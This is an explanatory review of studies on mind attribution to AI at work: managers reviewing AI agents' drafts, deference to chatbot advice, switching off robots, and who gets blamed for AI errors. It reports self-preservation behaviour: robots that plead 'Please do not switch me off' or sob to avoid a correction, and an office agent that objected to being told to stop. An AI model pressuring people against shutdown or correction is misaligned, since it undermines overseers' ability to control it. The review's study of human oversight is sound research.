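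Wiles prefers a third explanation, that managers treat the work as someone else's. She told Dunham that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think Steve had made it. In her view, the managers didn't necessarily think ALEX-3's work was good, and their attitude was more like "it's already not my job". This fits the combination of results better than trust does, because a manager who trusted ALEX-3 would have no reason to ask for another reviewer. In the newer version of the paper, Wiles and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect, according to Heil, and point out that a request for review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone".

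But Alex's work was someone else's too, and managers didn't neglect it, so Wiles's explanation needs something more to account for the difference. Perhaps managers feel a duty to supervise a new colleague, who will learn from corrections and might be hurt by unfair ones. There is slight evidence for this: managers who read about Alex were about eight points more willing to give feedback or coaching than those who read about a tool, while reading about ALEX-3 made little difference. Another possibility, from Dunham's article, is that managers assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee, which would be a form of trust after all, though in the company rather than the AI.

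The managers may also have reasonably decided that careful checking wasn't worth their time. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who weighs the time and effort of checking against the personal benefit, and shows that even an unbiased worker can rationally check less than their employer would want. Very small differences in how well people can check may then lead to large differences in how much they check. In a firm where an AI agent is officially responsible for a piece of work, a manager might correctly expect less blame for missing its errors and spend the time on something else. The problem would then be incentives, and training managers to remember that AI has no mind wouldn't solve it.

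A fairly simple experiment could help separate these explanations. All the managers would review ALEX-3's drafts, but half would be told beforehand that they alone are responsible for any error they miss. This should restore their accuracy if they have been treating the work as someone else's, but help less if they overestimate ALEX-3's judgement. Asking both groups whether ALEX-3 can plan, understand or feel would show whether attributing a mind to it is related to how accurately they review its work.

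Wiles assumes in her advice to employers that clear ownership will help. She told Dunham that "every agent is owned by a person" and that this person should answer for its mistakes. The draft adds that firms should set minimum standards for reviewing important work, so that managers can't rely on a second reviewer instead of checking it themselves. This advice is sensible, and a firm has little to lose by trying it, but the experiment didn't test whether it works.

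### What EU law asks of the person checking

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

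Under the original Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

These rules probably wouldn't cover most of the work in the Wiles experiment. An agent that drafts budget reports isn't normally high-risk under the Act. AI used to select job candidates or evaluate workers is usually high-risk, but an agent that only drafts job descriptions may not be.

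Where the rules do apply, they address some of these problems better than others. The warning about automation bias is meant for managers who believe everything an AI system produces. The managers who read about ALEX-3 seem to have had a different problem, because they wanted the work checked but checked it less well themselves. They had the authority to correct every error and had been told to look for errors. Article 14 concerns the design of the system, and neither article restricts what an employer calls it. A firm could buy an AI system that meets every requirement, name it ALEX-3 and place it on its organization chart under the manager who is supposed to oversee it.

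## Does seeing a mind in AI make people less willing to overrule it?

It depends on what kind of mind they see and what overruling the AI involves. People who think ChatGPT reasons well accept more of its advice, while people who think it has feelings accept slightly less. When a small robot begged students not to switch it off, about a third left it on. Nobody seems to have tested any of this on workers and the AI they use. In interviews, workers gave more ordinary reasons for going along with AI, such as being unable to change its decision.

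An override can mean rejecting a recommendation, correcting something the AI is already doing, or switching it off. Seeing a mind could affect each differently:

| If a worker credits an agent with | Rejecting its advice | Correcting it mid-task | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Less likely, because it probably knows better | Less likely, because it may have a good reason | Less likely, but only because it is useful |
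| Feelings | Little effect | Some reluctance to upset it | Most reluctance, because this could seem like harm |
| Motives of its own | More likely, because the advice may be slanted | More likely | More likely |

These are only predictions, though the one about feelings fits Gray and colleagues' finding that people tie harm to conscious experience more than to agency.

### Taking advice from ChatGPT

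In the most direct test, which concerns advice, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population (*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*). After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The researchers had actually taken these choices from earlier participants, so the advice was right about 62% of the time, no more often than the people receiving it.

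Before or after this task, everyone rated ChatGPT's consciousness and 20 other mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten of the 20, such as planning, reasoning and knowing, made up an intelligence score, which is close to agency, and the other ten, such as happiness, fear and guilt, made up an experience score.

When ChatGPT disagreed with them, people changed their answer 58% of the time. Those who rated its intelligence 20 points higher changed their answer about six percentage points more often. Those who credited it with more subjective experience changed their answer less often, though this link was weaker. The single rating of consciousness had a slight negative correlation with taking advice (−0.10), and there was strong evidence against a positive one.

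Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so doubt its facts. That may be true for population figures, but a manager seeking advice about a grieving employee might prefer an AI that seems to understand grief. The researchers expect the balance to depend on the task. The average experience score was only 12, so this part of the result depends on the minority who credited ChatGPT with much feeling.

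The link with intelligence may have little to do with minds. A person could say that a good atlas "knows" the population of Colombia, and sensibly consult it, without thinking it has a mind. The researchers also did not randomly assign anyone to believe that ChatGPT was intelligent, so people who already trusted it may have rated its intelligence more highly.

Chen and colleagues did use random assignment. Their companion video raised ratings of thinking but didn't clearly make people accept more answers. That doesn't necessarily contradict the link, because on Colombatto and colleagues' figures, a rise that small should increase acceptance by only about three percentage points, and Chen and colleagues' experiment was too small to distinguish such an increase from chance.

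Deferring to the advice barely changed participants' accuracy, which was 62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after it. They had no way to look up the answer, so their deference wasn't quite overreliance. An accounts clerk who doubts an AI agent can usually open the original invoice, and the experiment doesn't show whether attributing intelligence to the agent would make her less likely to check.

People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they took no more of its advice. The survey of 751 US employees also relied on what people said about trust, so it may be weak evidence of how often they override AI.

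People who often used companion apps such as Replika saw more consciousness in ChatGPT and took less of its advice. How often they used ordinary chatbots did not predict either. This is some evidence against the worry, raised by Colombatto and Fleming's earlier survey, that using ChatGPT more leads people to see it as conscious.

### Making the chatbot more humanlike

Earlier experiments suggested that humanlike design might make people defer to AI. Colombatto and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had features like a name and a voice, and other research in which people were slower to lose trust in a humanlike agent after seeing it make mistakes.

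The largest recent experiment found that making a chatbot more humanlike had no overall effect on trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with a chatbot for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a human name, used emojis, varied its response speed and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike version was neutral, factual and quick. Participants then chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI in a game with real incentives.

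The two versions received almost exactly the same number of points (d = 0.002), and the experiment was large enough to rule out a small effect of 0.2. The humanlike design led people to send more messages (d = 0.25). The researchers did this work at Google, which sells its own chatbot and has an interest in humanlike design being harmless, but they registered their main criteria in advance and published the conversations.

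This is good evidence about humanlike design but much weaker evidence about mind attribution. On a five-point scale, people rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher for being humanlike, but no higher for intelligence, competence or consciousness. If people defer to AI because it seems competent, a design that doesn't make it seem more competent shouldn't change how much they defer. Entrusting points to a chatbot after a chat about food is also very different from deciding whether its sales forecast is wrong. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for medical or financial advice.

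The average may also hide differences between countries. In Brazil the humanlike features raised self-reported trust, and in Japan one version lowered it. These findings are tentative because each version had only about 100 people per country, but a multinational firm's offices may not all respond alike.

The same team's earlier study, of 1,100 people in ten countries, suggests why high ratings of consciousness may not affect behaviour much. After a short chat, 75% rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious. But when the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants talked instead about how the conversation flowed, how fast the chatbot replied and whether it understood their point of view. If people agree that a chatbot is conscious only when a questionnaire raises the idea, they may not think of it when deciding whether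 to reject the chatbot's advice.

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight designs for a decision-support AI with about 1,250 participants. Humanlike writing made the AI seem more humanlike, a photograph of a person possibly helped a little, and a human name had no effect by itself. Together, the designs explained only 1.6% of the variation in how humanlike people found the AI. A firm that renamed its agent from "Heath" to "Ledger Bot" but kept the chatty messages would probably change very little about how humanlike it seemed.

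Suspicion could instead make people more willing to overrule AI. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people held several conversations with a humanlike chatbot called Day. Some felt that it was pushing the conversation along, but participants still set limits and steered it towards their own topics. Half of them tested it. One tried to catch it getting the current year wrong, and another said "I love you" to see whether it had human traits. These tests may have come from curiosity about the technology as much as from distrust, and nobody was relying on Day to get a job done. Still, the study suggests that people can see intentions in a chatbot without deferring to it.

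### Insisting when a machine protests

Researchers have studied advice much more than corrections to a task under way. The closest experiments involve a robot that objects to an order. In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, Briggs and Scheutz had students tell a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of cans. The robot had just finished building the red tower in front of them and announced it was very proud of it. With half the students, the robot protested when they ordered it to destroy that tower. It said it had worked really hard on it, pleaded and, if the student kept insisting, knelt and made a sobbing noise.

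All ten students with the obedient robot had it knock down the red tower, compared with six of the ten who heard the protest. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the published p-value of 0.043 comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.087. But in a later group of 14, where a second robot protested on the builder's behalf, half also spared the tower.

It's doubtful that the students who gave in did so because they saw more of a mind in the robot. In one group of 13, those who went ahead were more likely to think someone was controlling the robot remotely, which would be a good reason to ignore its tears. But answers to other questions about its agency didn't differ, and the remote-control result didn't recur in the group of 14. The protest made students much less comfortable giving the order, but those who went ahead reported about as much discomfort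 as those who relented. Students also had little to lose by giving in, since the instructions encouraged them to topple more than one tower but required only one.

An agent's protest can also contain useful information. If an agent objects to deleting a folder because another team used it yesterday, a sensible worker will pause whether or not they think the agent cares. The office agent that privately objected to being told to stop talking gave no such reason and only asked for tact. An experiment could separate these cases by having an agent object to the same correction, citing either a fact or a feeling.

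### Switching off a robot that begs

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known experiment on switching off a machine, reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*. They had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a NAO robot, planning a week and answering questions. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot cried "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of staying in the dark.

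| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Left the robot on | 13 of 43 | 1 of 42 |
| Average hesitation before switching it off, after friendly conversation | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Average hesitation before switching it off, after task-focused conversation | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The objection clearly worked on some people, but only 43 heard it, so the true share who would leave the robot on could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. The friendly conversation made no significant difference to the decision. People hesitated longest when the objection came from a robot that had shown no emotion before. Horstmann and colleagues think the sudden outburst clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. Times in that group varied widely, so a few very slow participants may also have raised the average.

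The participants' reasons are the best evidence that seeing a mind in the robot played a part. Of the 14 who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. One wrote that a good person doesn't want to put "anything or anyone" in a position to feel fear. But others left it on because they had been given the choice, wanted to see what it would do next, or were afraid of doing something wrong. Participants also rated how humanlike and how alive the robot seemed, but the researchers didn't report whether those who left it on gave higher ratings. Leaving the robot on also harmed nobody, whereas an AI agent that is paying the wrong suppliers has to be stopped.

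A later experiment made the decision more like one at work by giving people a clear order. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 Hungarian students to turn a NAO robot off when they had finished a task. When they reached for the button, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." 35 of them (33%) left it on. This is close to the 30% in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, so an order to switch off may do less to counter a plea than expected. But the two experiments differed in too many other ways for a precise comparison, and every student in the later one heard the plea, so it can't show how many would have left the robot on anyway.

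Putting people in charge of the robot didn't significantly change how many left it on either. Őrsi and colleagues had some students direct the robot, some work with it as an equal and some only talk to it. Those in charge were quicker to refuse the plea and slower to grant it. A firm therefore can't assume that calling an employee an AI agent's "manager" will make them more willing to stop it, though they might decide to do so sooner.

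Many studies use hesitation to measure how alive a machine seems, but hesitation is hard to interpret. In a 2007 experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, participants heard that switching off a robot would erase its memory and personality, and the robot then begged for its life. IEEE Spectrum reports that people hesitated almost three times as long when the robot had been clever and agreeable, but Őrsi and colleagues report that all of them switched it off. *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* found that people who hesitated to hit a robot were thinking about its cost, suspecting a trick, fearing the consequences or planning how to hit it. A worker who pauses before shutting down an expensive system may likewise be thinking about the cost of repairs.

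People can also describe a shutdown as a death and still go through with it. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to sort screws beside an industrial robot arm and then switch it off so that it wouldn't overheat. For half of them, the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, and 17 of those 20 described this in words such as "dying". For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up first, and 17 of 20 used more neutral descriptions, such as going to sleep. The study measured how students reacted to the shutdown, not whether they would refuse to carry it out, and the arm wasn't made to plead with them. The result suggests a simple way to make a shutdown less unpleasant, but the gentler movement also made the robot seem more intelligent and alive, which might make some people more reluctant to switch it off the next time.

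There seems to be no close chatbot version of these experiments. The nearest is in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), where people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and then rated how its reply made them feel, including how curious they were about what it would say next. But someone could keep talking out of curiosity without any concern for the chatbot, and closing a chat window doesn't switch a chatbot off. Many office systems serve hundreds of people at once, so most users couldn't switch them off.

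### When workers aren't allowed to say no

Participants in these experiments could always override the machine, but many workers can't. For *From Tool to Agent*, researchers visited 16 US workers who had used an AI system for at least three months and interviewed each for about an hour and a half. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management settings, which included crew members at a chain as well as managers. The systems filled a different role in each field:

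| Role of the AI | Example | Who decides | What overriding it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software that flags possible problems on a scan | The doctor | Professional judgement, which the job already calls for |
| Arbiter | Software that approves or denies loans | The AI system | Powers that bank staff mostly lacked |
| Manager | Software that assigns shifts or recommends whom to hire | The worker or a manager, but the AI's output is the default | A justification to colleagues or bosses |

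Bank staff were the clearest case of workers held responsible for decisions they didn't control. "The system is the one that approves or denies it", one banker explained, but customers asked the banker why they had been refused. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical costs or a natural disaster. The managers thought the system had misjudged some of these cases, but they had little opportunity to add the missing context or change the result. The study calls this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which staff still had to answer for decisions after the power to make them had moved to the AI.

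These bankers were evidently willing to disagree with the system, so thinking it less intelligent would not have helped their customers. They needed a way to record an exception and get someone to act on it.

In the management settings, people could override the AI's output but had to explain why. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A recruiter in that position might accept a poor recommendation to avoid defending another choice, without thinking that the system understood the candidates. They might also accept it because the system seemed intelligent, and the need to justify a different choice would then make them even more likely to defer.

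One crew member's account is a rough test of these explanations. The system told staff which station to work at, and someone visited to check that they complied. After a visit, the crew obeyed for a while and then went back to doing what they preferred. Their obedience seems to have depended on whether a person was checking, which shouldn't have mattered so much if they obeyed out of respect for the system's mind. This is only one worker's account, but it's more informative than a trust rating because it describes what the crew did.

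The wider pattern is less decisive than it appears. The researchers classed a system as a manager partly because departing from its output required a justification, and as an assistant partly because overriding it was normal practice. A "manager" was therefore harder to override by definition. Each role also came from a different field, so the interviews can't show whether the differences come from the AI's role or from the habits of doctors or bankers. The interviews also offer little evidence about time pressure, although expert users did want short signals they could check quickly.

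The interviews didn't measure mind attribution, either. One crew member called the scheduling system "a new manager", but then talked about the weekly inspection, which suggests the comparison was about being supervised. Loan and scheduling software may also give people little reason to see a mind in it, since it doesn't have to hold a conversation. An agent that explains itself in the first person and says it would "appreciate" some patience might produce the kind of reluctance seen in the robot experiments, even in someone with full authority to stop it.

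A bank could test both explanations at once by letting staff in some branches reverse a denial after writing a short reason, and separately varying whether the system presented its decisions in plain or humanlike language. If the power to reverse decisions made a large difference and the language made almost none, the bank would know that authority was the main obstacle. It would also have to check whether the reversals were correct. And the power to override helps only if people notice the mistake, but some managers became worse at noticing mistakes when they believed an AI employee had done the work.

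## Who gets the blame when work done with AI goes wrong?

Most of the blame goes to people, even when the AI seems to have a mind. Crediting an AI system with a mind makes people blame it more, but the increase is usually small, and the blame on the people involved often stays the same. When a person and an AI system share a job and nobody knows which of them made the mistake, people hold the person more responsible than if the partner were human. Nearly all of this evidence comes from volunteers who judged invented mistakes or took part in short laboratory tasks. It concerns perceived accountability (whom people hold answerable) and can't show who loses a bonus or a job in a real firm.

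### Does blame move to an AI that seems to have a mind?

People usually blame someone for harm because they think that person could have foreseen it and acted differently. They may therefore also blame an AI system that seems able to plan and choose. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, proposed that people blame AI systems because they attribute guilty states of mind, which lawyers call mens rea, to them. If people then placed less blame on those who built or used the system, a firm could avoid responsibility by blaming its software.

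*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested both steps in three studies. In the first, 180 people recruited online each read three stories based on real incidents. In one, an AI called Mia labelled a man's photographs of his African American friends as gorillas. Participants rated the AI on abilities such as planning, making intentional decisions and feeling emotions, then divided responsibility among four parties. On average, they assigned 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI.

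People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share of the blame. Each extra point on the seven-point mind scale was associated with 3.8 percentage points more blame for the AI and about three points less for the company. The shares given to the programmer and the government didn't fall significantly. Surprisingly, perceived experience predicted the AI's share better than perceived agency did, even though Gray and colleagues had linked punishment to agency. But the average experience score was only 1.6 out of 7, so this result depends on a minority who thought the AI could feel or had a personality.

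For the second study, Joo varied the description of the AI. In one story, a university's AI put high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. Some participants read that the AI was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee and has a dog. The others read about a program with no name or hobbies. This time the 163 participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7:

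| Party | AI with no personal details | AI with personal details |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 |

The personal details raised the AI's mind score and the blame on it (p = .02), though the effect on blame was small (f² = 0.03). Average blame on each human party also rose slightly, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

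Apart from the hobbies, the descriptions also differed in wording. Participants read either that Tay "determined the order" of vaccination or that the program "was used to determine the order". The second wording implies that somebody used the program, so the difference in blame may partly reflect who seemed to be acting.

In the third study, 101 participants read a story in which an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. In one version, the AI was called Tony, played the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". Participants again divided 100% of the blame, this time among five parties. The AI received 10.2% in the Tony version and 5.8% in the other (d = 0.35), while the company received 23.2% and 29.5% (d = −0.34). The shares of the programmer, the government and the company's AI management team didn't differ significantly between versions. Joo used one-sided tests, and the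 p-values for the AI and the company were just under 0.05. With ordinary two-sided tests, both would be between 0.08 and 0.09.

Blame on the AI rose in all three studies, although the third result is weak. The company's share fell in the two studies where shares had to total 100%, and no other human party's blame fell significantly in any of them. Participants weren't asked about an employee who had used the AI to do a job, so the studies can't show whether seeing a mind in an office agent would reduce blame on the worker who used it.

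### When blame has to add up to 100%

If shares of fault must total 100%, giving more to one party leaves less for the others, even when nobody considers them less at fault. In Joo's second study, the company's average rating rose from 5.63 to 6.04 when the AI had personal details. But when the ratings are converted into shares of all the fault, the company's share fell from 30.0% to 29.6%, because the AI's rating rose by a larger proportion.

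That doesn't fully explain the third study. The AI gained about 4.4 points there. If the other parties had given these up in proportion to their shares, the company would have lost about 1.4 points, but it lost 6.3. People may really have shifted blame away from the company, or the groups of about 50 may have differed by chance.

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2024) measured each party's blame separately, which avoided the problem. They wrote short accounts of accidents in 24 settings and had 145 people read eight each. In one account, a metal rod impaled a car-factory worker's shoulder. Some participants read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others read that "a fabrication machine" was moving it. Everything else was the same.

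On seven-point scales, the word "robot" raised perceived agency by 0.27 points and blame on the machine by 0.29. Blame on the manager responsible for safety barely changed (0.03 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.15). This is good evidence that the label didn't reduce the manager's blame, at least among strangers reading about an accident. In a second experiment, with 143 people, the label again raised agency and blame but did not change perceived experience, so the extra blame can't have come from thinking that robots have feelings.

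The relevant measure of blame depends on what a firm uses it for. Compensation is closer to a fixed sum, because each dollar a software supplier pays is a dollar the employer doesn't. Reprimands don't have to be divided this way, because a firm can reprimand a manager and also stop using the robot.

However, blame can shift between people even if the total isn't fixed. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024) compared harm caused by human drivers and soldiers with the same harm caused by autonomous cars and robot soldiers. As the human user became less involved, people blamed the user less and the manufacturers and the technology company's executives more. The result held across different ways of measuring blame. In two of Joo's studies, by contrast, the company got less blame. Those studies varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have, rather than how much the human user did.

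### Working beside a robot

The people in those studies were judging strangers. Someone who has just worked with a machine also has to judge their own part, and researchers were studying how people do this long before anyone used AI agents at work.

In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (2004), Hinds, Roberts and Jones asked 292 students to collect parts for an assembly team with a partner called Chip. For some students Chip was a man, for others a robot with a face, hair and a baseball cap, and for the rest the same robot in a silver casing. The man also steered both versions of the robot and spoke for them. The researchers built in problems, such as a drawer with too few parts, and gave everyone the same scores at the end.

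Students felt less responsible for the task when the robot looked human (4.64 out of 7, against 5.02 with the silver version). They also gave the humanlike robot more credit, but they didn't blame it significantly more (3.39 against 3.30, p = .63). Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, wrongly cite the experiment as showing that people blamed the humanlike robot more. People can feel less responsible for a task without blaming their partner more.

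Rank had a clearer effect on blame. Some students read that Chip was their supervisor, others that it was their peer or subordinate. They blamed a robot supervisor more (3.83, against 3.07 for a peer and 3.13 for a subordinate) and gave it less credit. Hinds and colleagues compare this with the Dilbert cartoons, in which the boss is useless. Students felt most responsible when they worked with the silver robot as their subordinate (5.24). A firm that wants its staff to feel responsible might choose a plain machine and give it a low rank. However, the study measured how humanlike the robots looked, not whether the students thought they had minds.

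People blame a robot more when it seems to act by itself. According to Kawai and colleagues' summary, Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, found that people gave more blame and more credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when that behaviour didn't contribute to the task. NC State reports a similar finding by Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan. In their workplace scenarios, an autonomous robot got almost as much blame as the human, while a robot that wasn't autonomous got almost none. Gillan asked whether employers would want efficient robots if people could blame the robots for errors, since this would make it harder to hold employees accountable.

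People will also blame a robot directly. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanlike robot called Robovie miscounted people's scores in a scavenger hunt and denied them a $20 prize. Most argued with it, some accused it of lying or cheating, and 65% later said it was at least partly to blame. Anyone who sincerely calls a robot a liar is attributing an intention to it. But the participants could see that Robovie had got the score wrong, and it was the only other party in the dispute.

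People may react differently when they can't tell whose fault a bad result was. Kawai and colleagues had 48 Japanese adults in their twenties play a ten-round game for money with a woman, a small robot and a computer. In each round, both players secretly chose whether to ask for more or let the other have it. The researchers falsely told participants that earlier players had averaged 500 yen, so everyone's winnings were disappointing. All three partners actually made their choices in a random order.

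People who saw more agency in the robot held it less responsible relative to themselves (r = −0.43), while those who saw more feeling in it held it more responsible (r = 0.34). Neither correlation was significant for the computer. Kawai and colleagues suggest that a clever robot seems unlikely to have caused a failure, whereas a robot with emotions might have acted selfishly. These correlations come from a small group playing for a few dollars, but they raise the possibility that some workers will blame themselves instead of making the AI a scapegoat. An employee who thinks her AI agent is brilliant may conclude, when a report comes out wrong, that she must have given it bad instructions.

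### Taking the blame for an AI partner

Greg Nyilasy and colleagues argue that pairing a worker with AI generally makes people hold the worker more responsible. In the four studies of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank. The employee's partner was either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation then found that the team had made a mistake, without establishing who had caused it. Participants moved a slider between the two partners, and a higher score meant that they held the employee more responsible:

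| Mistake | Whom they judged | AI partner | Human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| Falsified information (study 2) | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| Filing error (study 2) | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| Lending too much (study 3) | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
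| Discrimination (study 4) | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The paper's overview gives a 14-point difference for the falsified information, but the averages in its results differ by 13 points. The researchers didn't preregister the studies, so nobody can check whether they chose their analyses in advance. Still, the effect appeared in all six comparisons and was about as large for a filing error as for falsified records, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

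Nyilasy and colleagues think that people excuse the AI because they see it as less free to choose. A loan officer can question a recommendation or refuse to follow it, while an AI system works within limits that others have set. In the second study, people rated the employee as more autonomous relative to the partner when the partner was an AI. This difference accounted for 5.3 points of the 12-point effect, a little under half.

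In the fourth study, the researchers tested mind attribution as an alternative explanation. Participants rated whether the employee's partner, either an AI or a colleague, could tell right from wrong, understand how others feel, remember things and make plans. They attributed much less of a mind to the AI than to the colleague, but these ratings didn't significantly predict how they divided responsibility (p = .17). Threats to people's self-worth, tested in the third study, didn't explain the effect either.

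The evidence against mind attribution is weaker than it looks. No study measured both autonomy and mind, so none compared the two explanations directly. The autonomy and responsibility questions also used sliders with the same two partners at the ends, and answers to such similar questions tend to correlate. The mind questions, by contrast, were only about the partner. The four mind answers were also combined into one score that mixed thinking (agency) with feeling (experience). If agency lowers blame on a machine and experience raises it, as in Kawai and colleagues' game, the two effects could cancel out in that score.

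The slider made people assign responsibility to one partner or the other, so the employee's score could rise because the AI seemed a less suitable target than a colleague, even if people felt no more responsible themselves. The students in the parts depot rated their own responsibility separately, and they felt about as responsible beside a robot (4.83) as beside a person (4.81).

People accepted blame even when the story gave them no reason to, which the researchers find remarkable. Ordinary expectations about work explain this. Most people would expect an employee to check what an AI system does, but would expect a human colleague to answer for his or her own work. On that view, an AI error that the employee misses is partly the employee's error too.

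### Overseers with only one option

A worker who supervises AI may have very little say in what happens. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 274 people who watched videos of a delivery drone. In each of ten flights the drone got into trouble, and the overseer had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. For some people, a simulated AI system greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. The researchers made the drone crash on the last flight whatever anyone chose.

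Overseers with one permitted action felt much less responsible for the crash than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Overseers rejected every action in under 2% of decisions, so being able to refuse evidently didn't feel like much of a choice.

The paper's abstract states that judgements about the AI and its developer did not change, but the results support this only for the developer. Responsibility assigned to the AI differed significantly across the groups (p < .01), specifically between overseers with one option and those with six. The text doesn't give the direction of this difference. The effect was much weaker than the one on overseers' own responsibility.

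The scores didn't have to add up to a fixed total, and the overseers felt less responsible without any clear sign that they held the developer more responsible. Some of the responsibility may have disappeared instead of shifting to someone else. For a firm that employs overseers so that somebody will feel answerable, this is worse than responsibility being assigned to the wrong person.

Faas and colleagues found that people held the AI about as responsible as its developer, and concluded that people treated it as a moral agent. That infers a lot from responses to one statement, "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone." A person could agree with it and mean only that the system caused the crash, as faulty brakes can cause a car crash. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought the AI had intentions or feelings.

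Designers could also exploit the finding about two options by offering overseers a meaningless second choice to make them feel responsible again. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". For example, a bank could let its staff challenge loan refusals with a button that never changes the outcome, and then cite the button when a customer complains.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared the AI with. Joo compared two AIs, and the one that seemed to have more of a mind got more blame. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague, and the AI got less blame. Both results can be true if people place AI somewhere between a tool and a colleague. That would also fit the finding that managers at firms with AI agents on their org charts held themselves less accountable for an AI employee's drafts than for a tool's.

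How much blame the AI gets also depends on who else participants can blame. The AI got 8% of the responsibility in Joo's first study and 52% in the first bank study. The slider in the bank studies let participants divide blame only between the employee and the partner. It left out the bank that designed the process and the company that built the AI. Given the chance, many people would probably have moved some blame from both partners to these companies.

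Blame also depends on how clear the cause is. In Joo's stories, the AI plainly did the harmful thing. In the bank stories and the money game, nobody could tell what the cause was, so people had to rely on what they already believed about machines and themselves. When the facts are clear, they may matter more than who or what is being judged. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Employers could therefore prevent some unfair blame by keeping good records of what the AI agent and the employee each did.

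People who judge themselves are more lenient than people who judge others, with or without AI. In the fourth bank study, participants paired with an AI gave themselves 56 points but gave 64 to Jo, an employee in the same position. After a real mistake, a loan officer might accept that she was slightly more at fault than the software and still think her colleagues were being unfair to her.

Mind ratings didn't explain the results of the bank studies, as they should have if people blame an AI less than a colleague because it seems to have less of a mind. Researchers could test this explanation by leaving the cause of the bank's mistake unclear and separately varying whether the AI seems to have a mind and whether the bank lets it approve loans by itself. If only the permission mattered, Nyilasy and colleagues would be right that people look at what the AI is free to do. A firm could then influence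 blame more by changing an AI's permissions than by changing its personality.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, usually the nearest operator, who had only limited control over the system. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

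One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. Its angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

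The French investigators described a combination of causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the pilots' training. American news coverage focused on the pilots. One news report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had started replacing the sensors.

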